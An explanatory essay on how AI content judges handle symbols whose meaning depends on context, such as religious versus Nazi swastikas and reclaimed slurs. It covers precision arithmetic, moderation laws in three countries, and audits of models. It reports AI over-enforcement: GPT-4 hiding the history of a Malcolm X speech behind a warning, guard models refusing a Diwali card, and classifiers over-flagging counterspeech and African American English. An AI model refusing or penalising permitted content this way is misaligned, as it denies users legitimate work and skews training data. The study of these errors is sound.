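# How AI judges should treat symbols whose harm depends on community and context

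## Why can one symbol be hateful in one place and harmless in another?

The swastika is a cross with its four arms bent at right angles. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have drawn it for centuries as a sign of good fortune, and in 1920 the Nazi Party took a version of it as its emblem. Both uses survive. A swastika might appear on a family's Diwali card, on a Nazi flag in a photograph of a 1930s rally shown to a history class, or in spray paint on the door of a synagogue. Few people would want the same response to all three, but a machine that looked only for the shape could not distinguish them.

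Recognizing the symbol more accurately does not solve this. A machine that could always tell the Nazi swastika from the religious one would clear the Diwali card, but it would still have no way to separate the lesson from the vandalism, because the flag and the paint show the same emblem. A photograph of the painted door should also be judged differently if the congregation posts it to report the threat and ask for witnesses than if the vandal posts an identical one to boast.

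AI systems now make many such decisions for social networks, image generators and chatbots. An AI judge, meaning any AI system whose verdict on content has consequences, can make two kinds of error. Over-enforcement means removing, refusing or penalising content that the rule in force allows. Under-enforcement means leaving up or producing content that the rule forbids. Because both errors are defined by the rule, a judge that correctly applies a bad rule commits neither.

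### What changes the meaning

A symbol's meaning depends on who uses it, whom it targets, who sees it, and where and when it appears. The speaker matters most obviously with slurs. The n-word means something very different between two Black friends than it does when a stranger shouts it across a street. A slur in a song lyric may not target anyone in particular, while the same slur in a reply to a named person is an attack. A number that means nothing to most readers can be a greeting to the few who recognize it. A swastika over a shop door in Mumbai blesses the business, but few passers-by in Berlin would read it that way. A swastika on an American good-luck postcard from 1910 can't refer to the Nazi Party, which didn't exist yet.

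Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, name much the same factors: the conversation, the norms of the community, the speaker, the target and the relationship between them. They discuss Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for "toxicity", roughly the rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. Perspective receives a short piece of text and no information about who wrote it, to whom or where, so the same words get the same score everywhere.

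Whatever the community or context, it also matters whether someone uses a symbol or mentions it. Philosophers of language draw this distinction for words. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Similarly, someone who writes that Jews are greedy uses a stereotype, while someone who writes that the charge of Jewish greed goes back to medieval stereotypes mentions it in order to refute it. Quoting, reporting and condemning are all kinds of mention, and they can involve images as well as words, as when a teacher shows a swastika on a slide. A mention can still be hateful, since people also quote slogans with approval, but a judge that cannot recognise mention will punish people who object to hatred along with those who spread it.

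*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It paired hateful statements with expert-written replies that repeated some of the hateful wording to answer it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. When asked only whether a text was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged about 20%. The sample of hate speech was small, so these figures have margins of error of five to nine points either way. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 16% of the replies it had misread as use, and under 5% of those it had read correctly. The models are at least two generations out of date, but the link between the two errors is a reason to test directly whether a model can tell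 use from mention.

Symbols of disputed meaning fall into four rough families, and the factors weigh differently in each.

Religious symbols, the swastika above all, have a sacred life beside a hateful one. Place and occasion do most to separate the two.

Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for solidarity or pride. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) gives "queer" and the n-word as common examples. The speaker matters most here, because the same word is usually still an insult when someone outside the group says it.

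Gang signs are the colours, numbers and hand gestures that street gang members use to show allegiance. Their meaning depends mainly on place. A red cap may signal gang membership on a few streets but have no such meaning a few miles away.

Coded symbols carry a hateful meaning for insiders but look ordinary to outsiders. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter, and public catalogues of hate symbols list it. But 88 is also a birth year and the number of keys on a piano. The audience matters most with codes, and the date matters almost as much, because new codes appear and old ones fall out of use.

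### The four jobs of an AI judge

A moderation classifier decides whether a post on a social network stays up. If it mistakes the Diwali card for propaganda, the family loses the post and may get a strike, which counts towards suspension of the account. If it misses the vandal's boast, the threat reaches more people than it did on the door. Users usually have some recourse. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts for human staff, though lesser penalties can also harm users.

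A guard model checks text or images against a safety policy, often the requests sent to another model and the answers it returns. Its typical mistake is blocking a harmless prompt. For example, a designer asks an image generator for a Diwali card with a swastika and gets no image, and perhaps no explanation. There is no post to restore, and such errors seldom become public. The guard can also make the opposite mistake and let a generator produce new propaganda.

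The third job is grading. Developers use models to score the output of other models, in tests and during training, and to decide which texts a model should learn from. A grader that marks down every answer containing a reclaimed slur trains the other model to avoid the word in a history essay as well as in an insult, and a grader that misses coded hatred rewards answers that contain it. Perspective was used for this kind of work for years. Among the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate such models. It over-flagged reclaimed slurs, LGBTQ content and African-American English, so filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of that language from the training text. When Perspective also graded the finished model, it rewarded the model for the errors it had inherited. The evidence for this loop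 is qualitative, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in any one system, but the effect is likely if one tool does both jobs.

Assistants also make these judgments when they decide whether to help, and they can wrongly refuse a user. In September 2023, Boicel typed a passage from a Malcolm X speech containing the n-word into GPT-4. The system returned a content warning and withheld the speaker's name and the history of the speech. This was one informal test of an early product, but it is a clear example of a system treating the mention of a slur as a use of it. Such mistakes are likely to affect students and teachers. The opposite mistake, helping someone design a threatening leaflet, harms people who weren't part of the conversation.

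### Counting mistakes in 1,000 posts

Suppose a judge catches 80% of hateful posts and has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the posts that the rule allows. Whether it is usable depends on the base rate, which is how common hateful use is in a given setting. The table applies this judge to 1,000 invented posts in each of two places.

| | Ordinary feed | Extremist channel |
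|---|---|---|
| Base rate of hateful posts | 2% | 50% |
| Hateful posts | 20 | 500 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 16 | 400 |
| Hateful posts missed (under-enforcement) | 4 | 100 |
| Allowed posts | 980 | 500 |
| Allowed posts flagged (over-enforcement) | 49 | 25 |
| All flags | 65 | 425 |
| Precision | 16 of 65, or 25% | 400 of 425, or 94% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. The same judge is right about nearly every flag in the extremist channel but wrong about three in four in the ordinary feed. The ordinary feed has so many allowed posts that the 5% the judge wrongly flags outnumber all the hateful ones.

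If *b* is the base rate (the share of posts that are hateful), *c* is the share of hateful posts that the judge catches, and *f* is its false positive rate, then its precision is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Most flags are wrong in any setting where *b* is below *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 6% for this judge.

Real feeds are well below that line. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labeled each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The judge in the table would have a precision of about 22% on the Indian tweets, 10% at the average rate and 3% on the Kenyan tweets. These base rates cover every kind of hateful tweet, so they don't give the rate for any particular symbol. Among posts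 with a swastika, the hateful share is presumably close to zero in a temple's festival album and close to 100% in a neo-Nazi chat.

The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested did have this problem. Their average precision, which summarises precision across the thresholds a user might set, was 87% on short test cases written for the purpose, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets. The fall was partly due to the rarity of hateful posts among random tweets. The models also confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones, which were far more common, and flagged tweets that only mentioned hate speech. Some of the flagged replies may have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

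A judge can still achieve high precision where hatred is rare, but only if its false positive rate is tiny. To reach 90% precision in the ordinary feed, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than two of the 980 allowed posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook across all rules combined. How many false alarms are worth accepting for each hateful post caught is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

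### From classifiers to language models

Perspective is an older kind of judge, a classifier that learns from labelled examples and returns a score for a fixed category. Changing the category means collecting new labels and training again. This kind of classifier relies heavily on surface features. In Jigsaw's own early tests, as Hartmann and colleagues recount, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not (the right-hand column of the table), a mix found in hardly any real feed. Perspective still became a standard, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration, so publishers and researchers who relied on Perspective have to choose a replacement now.

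The replacements are mostly large language models, which can follow written instructions. A platform can give such a model its rule as text at the moment of judging, known as policy in the prompt, along with the post, the conversation and the speaker's profile. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma receive their policy this way. Hartmann and colleagues count this as progress on context, but object that it lets whoever writes the prompt define abuse, and that prompts can change as silently as the old models did. A language model that receives only the photograph of the synagogue door also lacks the same context the classifier did.

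Early comparisons of language models with Perspective are mixed. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer counterspeech replies than Perspective did, but on the random English tweets in *HateDay*, two small language models scored lower than Perspective (about 4% average precision against 10%). Those two models were tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems platforms use today.

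Meta has the largest deployment. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside review firms. It said the systems could adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words and the shifting meanings of emoji, which is the ability needed to judge disputed symbols. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the technology as large language models, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirmed that deployment was beginning. Language models have already replaced human reviewers for half of all review requests, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta wants them to handle nine in ten requests for some types of content by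 the end of the year.

Meta's case rests on tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages across its rules, so a model could achieve them while getting worse at judging swastikas and slurs. The successes Meta described in March involved scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation, which have quite different cues. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so if those reviewers tended to remove reclaimed slurs, the models could well do the same.

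*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which Meta staff say the company's moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta rejects that description, and neither side has published results for symbols. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, takes a position somewhere between the two in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It sees a chance of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warns that language models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October the Board had early, confidential access to Meta's system and was asking the public how such systems compare with the classifiers and human reviewers they replace.

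## How can a judge tell a religious swastika from a Nazi one?

"Swastika" is a Sanskrit word meaning roughly "well-being". Hindus draw the sign at thresholds and in new account books, Jains use it in temple ritual, and Buddhists carve it on statues. Similar crosses appear on ancient Greek pottery and, under the name "whirling log", in Navajo weaving. In the late nineteenth century, European racial theorists came to see the shape as the badge of an imagined Aryan race, and German nationalists were already using it when the Nazi Party adopted it. The Nazis called it the Hakenkreuz, or hooked cross.

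### What to call the Nazi emblem

Many Hindu, Buddhist and Jain groups want English speakers to use the German word for the Nazi emblem and keep "swastika" for the sacred one. Pushpita Prasad of the Coalition of Hindus of North America (CoHNA) argues for this in Religion News Service's *The Coast Guard’s fumble on Nazi emblem shows the symbol needs understanding*. Prasad mainly argues that the shared name harms people who have nothing to do with Nazism. Neighbours have marked homes as hateful for displaying the symbol, employers have investigated staff, and Native American rug sellers have received threats. Prasad also blames the confusion on faulty translations at the start of the Second World War. That claim is doubtful because English-language newspapers were writing about the "swastika flag" by the mid-1930s, but the case for a separate name doesn't depend on how the confusion began.

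One objection to a new name is that it would hide the word under which the harm was done. The Jewish War Veterans wrote in a letter to the US Coast Guard (JWV (2025)) that identifying the swastika as a hate symbol "affirms historical truth". Rabbi Jonah Pesner of the Reform movement, in a letter that JNS quotes, allowed only education and history as settings in which a swastika is not hateful. Taken literally, that would make the swastika on a Hindu doorway hateful, though Pesner was writing about a military service. Neither letter discusses the word "Hakenkreuz", but they suggest a problem that replacing the familiar word could cause. A congregation that finds a swastika on its door would have to report the threat in a term that many of its neighbours don't know. Jewish opinion varies, and Prasad quotes the Holocaust historian Jeff Kelman in support of separating the symbols.

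The new name also does little to distinguish the Nazi symbol from the religious one outside English. "Hakenkreuz" is the ordinary German word for the shape. The French text of Canada's new hate-symbols law, as the Parliament of Canada published it, uses the everyday French term, "croix gammée", and relies on the adjective "Nazi" to narrow it. An AI judge's written policy should include both names and state that religious swastikas are allowed. A rule that says only "no swastikas" bans religious ones too, and a model given only "no Hakenkreuz" may not connect the rule with a user's report of a swastika on a synagogue.

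### The Coast Guard's "potentially divisive" label

In late 2025, the US Coast Guard tried a different solution by using a milder term for every swastika. Equal Justice Initiative's *U.S. Coast Guard Drops Policy on Hate Incidents* describes a November manual that downgraded swastikas and nooses from hate symbols to "potentially divisive" ones and allowed symbols widely identified with hatred in private spaces such as military housing. According to PBS News, within hours of press reports about the plan, the Coast Guard issued a firmer policy that prohibited both symbols.

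The milder wording took effect anyway in mid-December (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Deborah Lipstadt, a historian and former US envoy on antisemitism, called the decision "terrifying", and Senator Jacky Rosen held up the nomination of the Coast Guard's new commandant. On 18 December the Coast Guard deleted the wording (*Coast Guard abruptly deletes swastika, noose entry from policy manual*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and Rosen lifted the hold (Military Times, 2025). The New Jersey congressional delegation later demanded language explicitly classifying swastikas as prohibited hate incidents, after someone drew one on a bathroom wall at a Coast Guard training center.

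The label "potentially divisive" did not distinguish one swastika from another, though it might look like an acknowledgement that the symbol has more than one meaning. It also covered the noose. The exception for private spaces would have protected both a Hindu sailor's shrine and a Nazi flag in the next room. An AI judge that gives every swastika a middling risk score makes the same mistake, because it overstates the risk of the shrine and understates the risk of the flag.

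### Why the shape is not enough

A swastika's angle and shape don't reliably show whether it is religious or Nazi. New India Abroad, a news outlet for the Indian diaspora, gives the common rule that the Nazi emblem is rotated 45 degrees and has straight ends, unlike the Hindu one. The rule works for the Nazi Party flag, but Hitler's personal standard had an upright swastika, and the badge of the SS division Nordland had one with curved arms. The rule can also mistake a non-Nazi swastika for a Nazi one, because traditional East Asian textiles link swastikas along the diagonal and a pendant on a chain can hang at any angle.

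The direction of the arms is a less reliable guide than whether the symbol is tilted. Hindus usually draw the arms turning clockwise, as the Nazis did, although many people believe that sacred swastikas turn anticlockwise. East Asian Buddhists usually do draw them anticlockwise, but a mirrored selfie or a thin flag photographed from behind reverses the direction.

Dots help more, because Hindus often put one in each quarter of the cross and Jains set three dots and a crescent above it. A judge that sees these marks has good evidence that the drawing is religious. Their absence proves very little, since Buddhist swastikas and whirling logs normally have none. If the caption praises Hitler, the post is still praise for Hitler even when the swastika has dots.

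A black swastika on a white disc in a red field is almost always the Nazi flag or a picture of it. Colour is less useful for identifying graffiti, because vandals use whatever paint they have and red is also a popular colour for Hindu swastikas. Surrounding objects can mislead too. A swastika on a military uniform isn't necessarily Nazi, since soldiers in the US Army's 45th Infantry Division wore a yellow one on a red patch until the 1930s, in tribute to Native Americans. And a vandal can paint a Nazi swastika inside a Hindu temple, among oil lamps and statues of gods that suggest worship.

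The script around a swastika can help identify its meaning, but this clue has exceptions too. Hindi or Chinese text makes a religious meaning more likely, and East Asian fonts include the swastika as an ordinary character, so it can appear in a line of text without a picture. But Mongolia, a largely Buddhist country, has had a neo-Nazi group whose name means "White Swastika".

In most pictures, several of these cues are present and agree, so a competent vision model should classify them correctly. A plain swastika in a single colour on a bare wall is harder to judge because the image contains almost no cues.

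### Caption, occasion, place and target

For an image like that, the judge needs information from outside the frame. A caption is the easiest source to use. "Happy Diwali from our family" is enough in most cases, if the model can read the language. But many pictures have no caption, and a description such as "antique brass swastika, 1920s" doesn't establish whether the symbol is religious or Nazi.

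The occasion can help a judge tell the two apart. Hindus draw swastikas for weddings, for a new house or car, and at Diwali, while neo-Nazis celebrate Hitler's birthday on 20 April. But Hindu couples marry on 20 April too, so a judge should use the date only to adjust how likely each meaning is.

Location can help a judge, but whose property the symbol is on matters more than which country it is in. A rule that treated swastikas as religious in India and as Nazi in the United States would fail the thousands of American homes where, as Prasad points out, the sacred symbol hangs. A Hindu family paints the symbol on its own threshold, while a vandal paints it on someone else's. This rule of thumb also fits the case of the bathroom wall at the training center, where a religious motive is hard to imagine.

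Ownership is limited evidence, because a neo-Nazi can hang a flag on his own porch. The best sign of hostility is a target, such as a named person, a synagogue or a colleague's locker. When there is a target, the number of dots on the swastika hardly matters. Otherwise, the judge still has to work out what the display would mean to the people who see it. Prasad mentions a Jewish student in Washington whom a university suspended in 2015 for displaying a swastika brought back from India, which the student hoped would start a conversation. The object was religious and, by Prasad's account, so was its origin, but people who passed it couldn't know either.

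### How three countries write the line into law

Legislators have had to define these distinctions in terms courts can apply. Canada, Germany and Australia all ban some displays of the Nazi emblem, and their laws differ most in what prosecutors must prove.

| | Canada | Germany | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group by displaying the Nazi Hakenkreuz in public | Publicly using symbols of banned or former Nazi organisations, including the Hakenkreuz | Publicly displaying the Nazi hakenkreuz in a way that meets a harm test |
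| Lookalikes | Covered if likely to be the Nazi emblem | Covered if confusingly similar | Covered if likely to be mistaken for the Nazi emblem |
| Religious use | Not named, but a general "legitimate purpose" defence exists | Not named, but the exceptions end with "similar purposes" | Named as a legitimate purpose |
| State of mind | Prosecution must prove wilful promotion of hatred | Prosecution need not show approval of Nazism | Prosecution must show at least recklessness about whether the symbol is prohibited |
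| Doubt about purpose | The defence does not expressly require the accused to prove it | Opposition to Nazism must be obvious at first glance | Defendant must point to evidence of a legitimate purpose |

Canada's Combatting Hate Act came into force on 18 July 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026). The first draft, the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2025), banned "the Nazi Hakenkreuz, also known as the Nazi swastika", and named religion among the legitimate purposes for a display. The final text, the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026), drops both phrases. CoHNA had campaigned for "Nazi Hakenkreuz" in place of "swastika", and New India Abroad reports that the group welcomed the result.

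The final text of Canada's Bill C-9 no longer names religion as a legitimate purpose for displaying a symbol, but a less noticed edit probably protects temples better than that word did. The draft covered a lookalike if people were likely to confuse it with the Nazi emblem, as they do with Hindu swastikas. The final text covers a lookalike only if it is likely to *be* the Nazi emblem. A temple's swastika isn't, and the temple isn't wilfully promoting hatred, so a case against it should fail before anyone needs a defence. If a defence were needed, the temple could still rely on the open-ended list of legitimate purposes, which gives journalism, education and art as examples. The Attorney General must also consent to any prosecution. Parliament separately repealed an older defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects and, as CCCC's *Bill C-9* (2026) recounts, declined to restore it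 despite appeals from faith groups. That defence concerned hateful speech, so its repeal shouldn't affect a swastika on a doorway.

In Germany, by contrast, the user's sympathies are mostly irrelevant. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a briefing from the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, explains that Section 86a of the Criminal Code aims to keep Nazi symbols out of public life altogether. The law exempts civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting and similar purposes. Courts have also exempted displays that plainly oppose Nazism, but a viewer must see the opposition at once, and it isn't enough for opposition to be the most probable reading. A crossed-out swastika is exempt, as is one in a rubbish bin. A drawing that combined a swastika with the European Union's flag was not exempt, and swastikas that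 critics spray on a political party's posters normally aren't either.

Section 86a has no specific exemption for religious swastikas, but they probably don't need one. Trips-Hebert (2021), in *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen*, a survey of the case law, notes that the section covers a symbol only if it stands for a particular banned organisation, which a Buddhist temple's swastika does not. However, the section also has a clause on lookalikes. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that similarity depends on the impression of a non-expert who does not look closely (Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH 3 StR 495/01* (2002)), and such a person might well mistake a religious swastika for a Nazi one. According to a ruling summarised by the law journal HRRS, courts must also ignore a symbol's surroundings when deciding whether it is banned. The temple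 would then matter only at the next step, when the court asks whether the display runs against the purpose of the law. The defendant would probably still be acquitted, but after more legal steps than in Canada.

Australia's federal law is the most explicit of the three about religion. The Attorney-General's Department's *Prohibited symbols offences* gives the sacred swastika in religious observance as an example of a legitimate purpose. Part of the harm test is whether a reasonable member of a targeted group would see the display as spreading racial hatred. "Public place" includes online content, so the offence can apply to online posts. The rule on lookalikes is broad. The department's example is a hakenkreuz with its lines skewed at slightly different angles, which is another reason for a judge not to rely on rotation.

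The religious exemption has become slightly weaker in one respect. Before January 2026, the absence of a religious or other legitimate purpose was part of the offence, so the prosecution had to prove it (the earlier wording is reproduced in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Publicly Displaying Prohibited Nazi Symbols or Giving Nazi Salute*). The Law Council of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* (2026) objected that the new bill moved an evidential burden to the defendant, who must now point to some evidence of a legitimate purpose before the prosecution has to disprove it. A family with a garlanded swastika above its door can easily point to such evidence. The Law Council also warned that outsiders to a culture may see resemblances that insiders would not. Its example was the Islamic profession of faith, which appears on the flag of Islamic State and in many places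 unconnected with the group.

In Australia, Victoria's ban of December 2022 applied to intentional public display of the Nazi Hakenkreuz, with up to 12 months in prison. A Victorian Government poster from 2022 states the religious exemption in its title, *The public display of the sacred Swastika is not banned*. In Tasmania, a swastika connected with Buddhism, Hinduism or Jainism is legal at a festival, in a business or at home, according to Tasmania Legal Aid's *Nazi symbols and gestures*. A gesture is an offence there only if the person knew or should have known its Nazi meaning. New South Wales punishes people who knowingly display a Nazi symbol without a reasonable excuse, according to the law firm Astor Legal.

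These differences change what counts as an error. A judge applying German law should flag the drawing of the swastika on the European flag. The same drawing is presumably legal in Canada, because a protest against the European Union doesn't promote hatred against a racial, religious or similar group. A platform that trained one model on German decisions and used it worldwide would flag too much in Canada, even if the model reproduced those decisions perfectly.

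### What detectors and tests measure

Companies were withdrawing religious swastikas long before AI made such decisions. In 1999 Nintendo discontinued a Japanese Pokémon card with a Buddhist swastika after complaints in the United States. In 2020 the fashion retailer Shein apologised for a swastika necklace and stopped selling it, while explaining that the symbol was Buddhist. Prasad reports that Uber banned a user in Australia whose given name was Swastika, but does not say whether software or a person made that decision.

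Early image detectors put religious and Nazi swastikas in the same category. Clarifai's *Hate Symbol Detector*, a commercial model last updated in March 2022, had only two classes, "confederate-battle-flag" and "swastika", which the company chose because it had training data for them. If such a detector finds both kinds of swastika equally well, it flags hateful and harmless ones at the same rate, so *c* equals *f* in the formula for precision, and precision equals *b*, the base rate. If one swastika in a hundred is hateful, 99 of every 100 swastikas it flags will be harmless. The detector could still have an excellent accuracy score, because a swastika carved on a temple would count as a correct detection.

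Current vision-language models, which take images and text together, can read the caption and follow a written exemption. They can therefore tell a religious swastika from a Nazi one, but that doesn't show how often they do. The newest relevant test, *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026), has 10,709 prompts for image generators. Each describes a scene that looks ordinary to most people but has a documented harmful meaning in one of six world regions. A language model scored each scene for harm from 0 to 10, once with instructions to judge as an anthropologist from the region and once with no cultural instructions. Its scores were 0.82 points lower on average without the instructions. On ordinary harmful prompts, which need no local knowledge, the two sets of scores roughly agreed.

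So a judge without cultural context misses some hatred, and moderation systems already in use had the same gap. The religious swastika is the reverse problem because it looks hateful to many outsiders and harmless to the people who use it. *CuRSE-Bench* includes only symbols that look unremarkable to outsiders, and Jang and colleagues removed those whose meaning was disputed or depended strongly on context, so the religious swastika fails both conditions. Their work does contain a hint of over-enforcement, however. When they rescored an older safety test, the judge without cultural instructions rated prompts about health advice at 6.8 for harm, while three of the regional judges rated them between 3.2 and 4.1.

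Neither Clarifai's description nor *CuRSE-Bench* gives an error rate for religious swastikas. Measuring one would require counting separately how many religious swastikas a model wrongly flags and how many hateful Nazi ones it misses. A single accuracy figure for "swastikas" could be high even if the model wrongly flagged every temple in the sample, particularly if there were few of them.

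## Can models tell reclaimed slurs from abuse?

Whether a slur is reclaimed or abusive often depends on who wrote it, which the post may not reveal. Take the post "Two f-words just moved into number 12", where the f-word stands for the slur against gay men. If one of the new residents writes it to friends, he is joking about himself and his husband, but if the man at number 10 writes it, it is abuse and also tells people where the couple live. Neither speaker is quoting anyone, so the distinction between use and mention doesn't help. A judge that sees only the sentence has to give both posts the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong.

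### How a slur gains a second meaning

*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) uses "queer" and the n-word to illustrate two kinds of reclamation that the philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word openly and with pride, and offer it to everyone as an acceptable name for the group. Activists handed out flyers titled "Queers Read This" at New York's Pride parade in 1990, and people outside the group now use "queer" too. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and don't offer it to outsiders. The in-group use of the n-word goes back to enslaved communities, where it came to mean something like a fellow survivor.

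Reclaimed slurs that outsiders may use need different rules from those that only group members may use. A straight critic can write about "queer cinema" without insulting anyone, but a white critic can't refer to Black actors by the n-word. A policy that only states "reclaimed slurs are allowed" gives a model no basis for deciding which words outsiders may use.

A reclaimed word can usually still hurt people because it gains a new meaning without losing the old one. People who despise the group keep using it as an insult, and the group can't stop them. Occasionally the new meaning replaces the old one, as it has with "gay", but the n-word still has both.

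Another philosopher, Claudia Bianchi, explains in-group use as a kind of irony. The speaker echoes the insult in order to reject the contempt behind it. The irony works only if listeners still know what a bigot means by the word, so on this view the reclaimed use depends on the hateful one. The speaker's identity matters because it is good evidence of irony. Friends can be confident that a gay man doesn't share the contempt he is echoing, but they have less reason to assume that of a stranger. Jusińska thinks Jeshion and Bianchi describe different stages of one process, in which the ironic use comes first and becomes a second meaning once enough people identify with it.

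Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* treats a slur as a conversational move that puts the speaker above the target. Someone from the same group can't easily make that move, which may be why the word often doesn't insult when a friend in the group says it. But if the audience hears an ordinary slur, the attempt to reclaim the word reinforces the contempt it was meant to mock. That risk is presumably greater online, where a post meant for friends can reach strangers who know nothing about its author.

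### Identity words, dialect and gender-queer speech

Researchers had found related errors long before platforms turned to language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in the abusive comments, so the classifiers treated the words themselves as signs of abuse and scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A classifier that penalises the ordinary name of a group is likely to penalise a slur for that group too, even when the speaker is reclaiming it.

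Classifiers showed a similar bias against African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. Perspective gave a friendly greeting containing the in-group form of the n-word a toxicity score of 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!"

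Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. With no information about the author, the workers said yes to 42.5% of them. The figure fell to 33% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30% when they also encouraged workers to think about the author's likely race. The 46% error rate is therefore probably too low, since a flag counts as correct whenever the original labellers made the same mistake.

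Other teams found the same pattern. A 2019 study, cited in the evidence review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The pattern persists in tools in current use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a popular open-source toxicity model and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

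Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested reclaimed slurs. They took 109 tweets by non-binary users, removed the slur from each and inserted eight LGBTQ slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged each resulting post twice, once supposing that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and once supposing that the writer did not. The annotators called 15.5% of the posts harmful with an in-group writer and 82.4% with an outsider. A rule that let group members say anything would have allowed that 15.5%, in which the writer was often using the slur against someone else.

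The models did badly on in-group posts. When the prompt gave no information about the author, at most 24% of the flags from GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral were right. The models improved only a little when told that an in-group member had written the post, and more when told that an outsider had. With the outsider label, GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the harmful outsider posts, up from 64%. Adding four worked examples, with reasons, gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 their best results on in-group posts, though most of their flags were still wrong.

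The models performed poorly even when the text clearly signaled group membership, with phrases such as "some of us". In posts where annotators agreed that the wording showed an in-group author, about one in twenty of GPT-3.5's flags was correct. This is partly because few of those posts were harmful. The test was also harder than one using typical posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that an older classifier had scored as highly toxic. But a judge that interpreted "some of us" correctly should have flagged far fewer of the in-group posts.

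### Nine systems and 300 posts

The most direct test of the systems that might replace Perspective is *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026), an audit that used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word (the slur against women). The posts came from a collection described in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), for which at least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community and chose between pride reclamation, insular reclamation and neither. Chance and Chang merged the two kinds of reclamation, counted "neither" as derogatory and treated the majority label as correct. By this standard, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

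They tested four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat. They also tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Perspective was the baseline.

Raw agreement with the annotators would be misleading because a model can agree with them by luck, so Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of posts on which the model and the majority of annotators agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. A model that answered "reclaimed" every time would agree with the majority on 59% of these posts but have a kappa of 0.

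Across all three slurs, kappa ran from −0.10 to 0.30. Even 0.30 is modest. A model with that score that used the two labels as often as the annotators did would agree with them on about two posts in three. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, except Llama 3.1, which reached only 0.04. With 100 posts per slur, a score slightly below zero could easily be bad luck, but luck can't explain why almost no system did better than chance.

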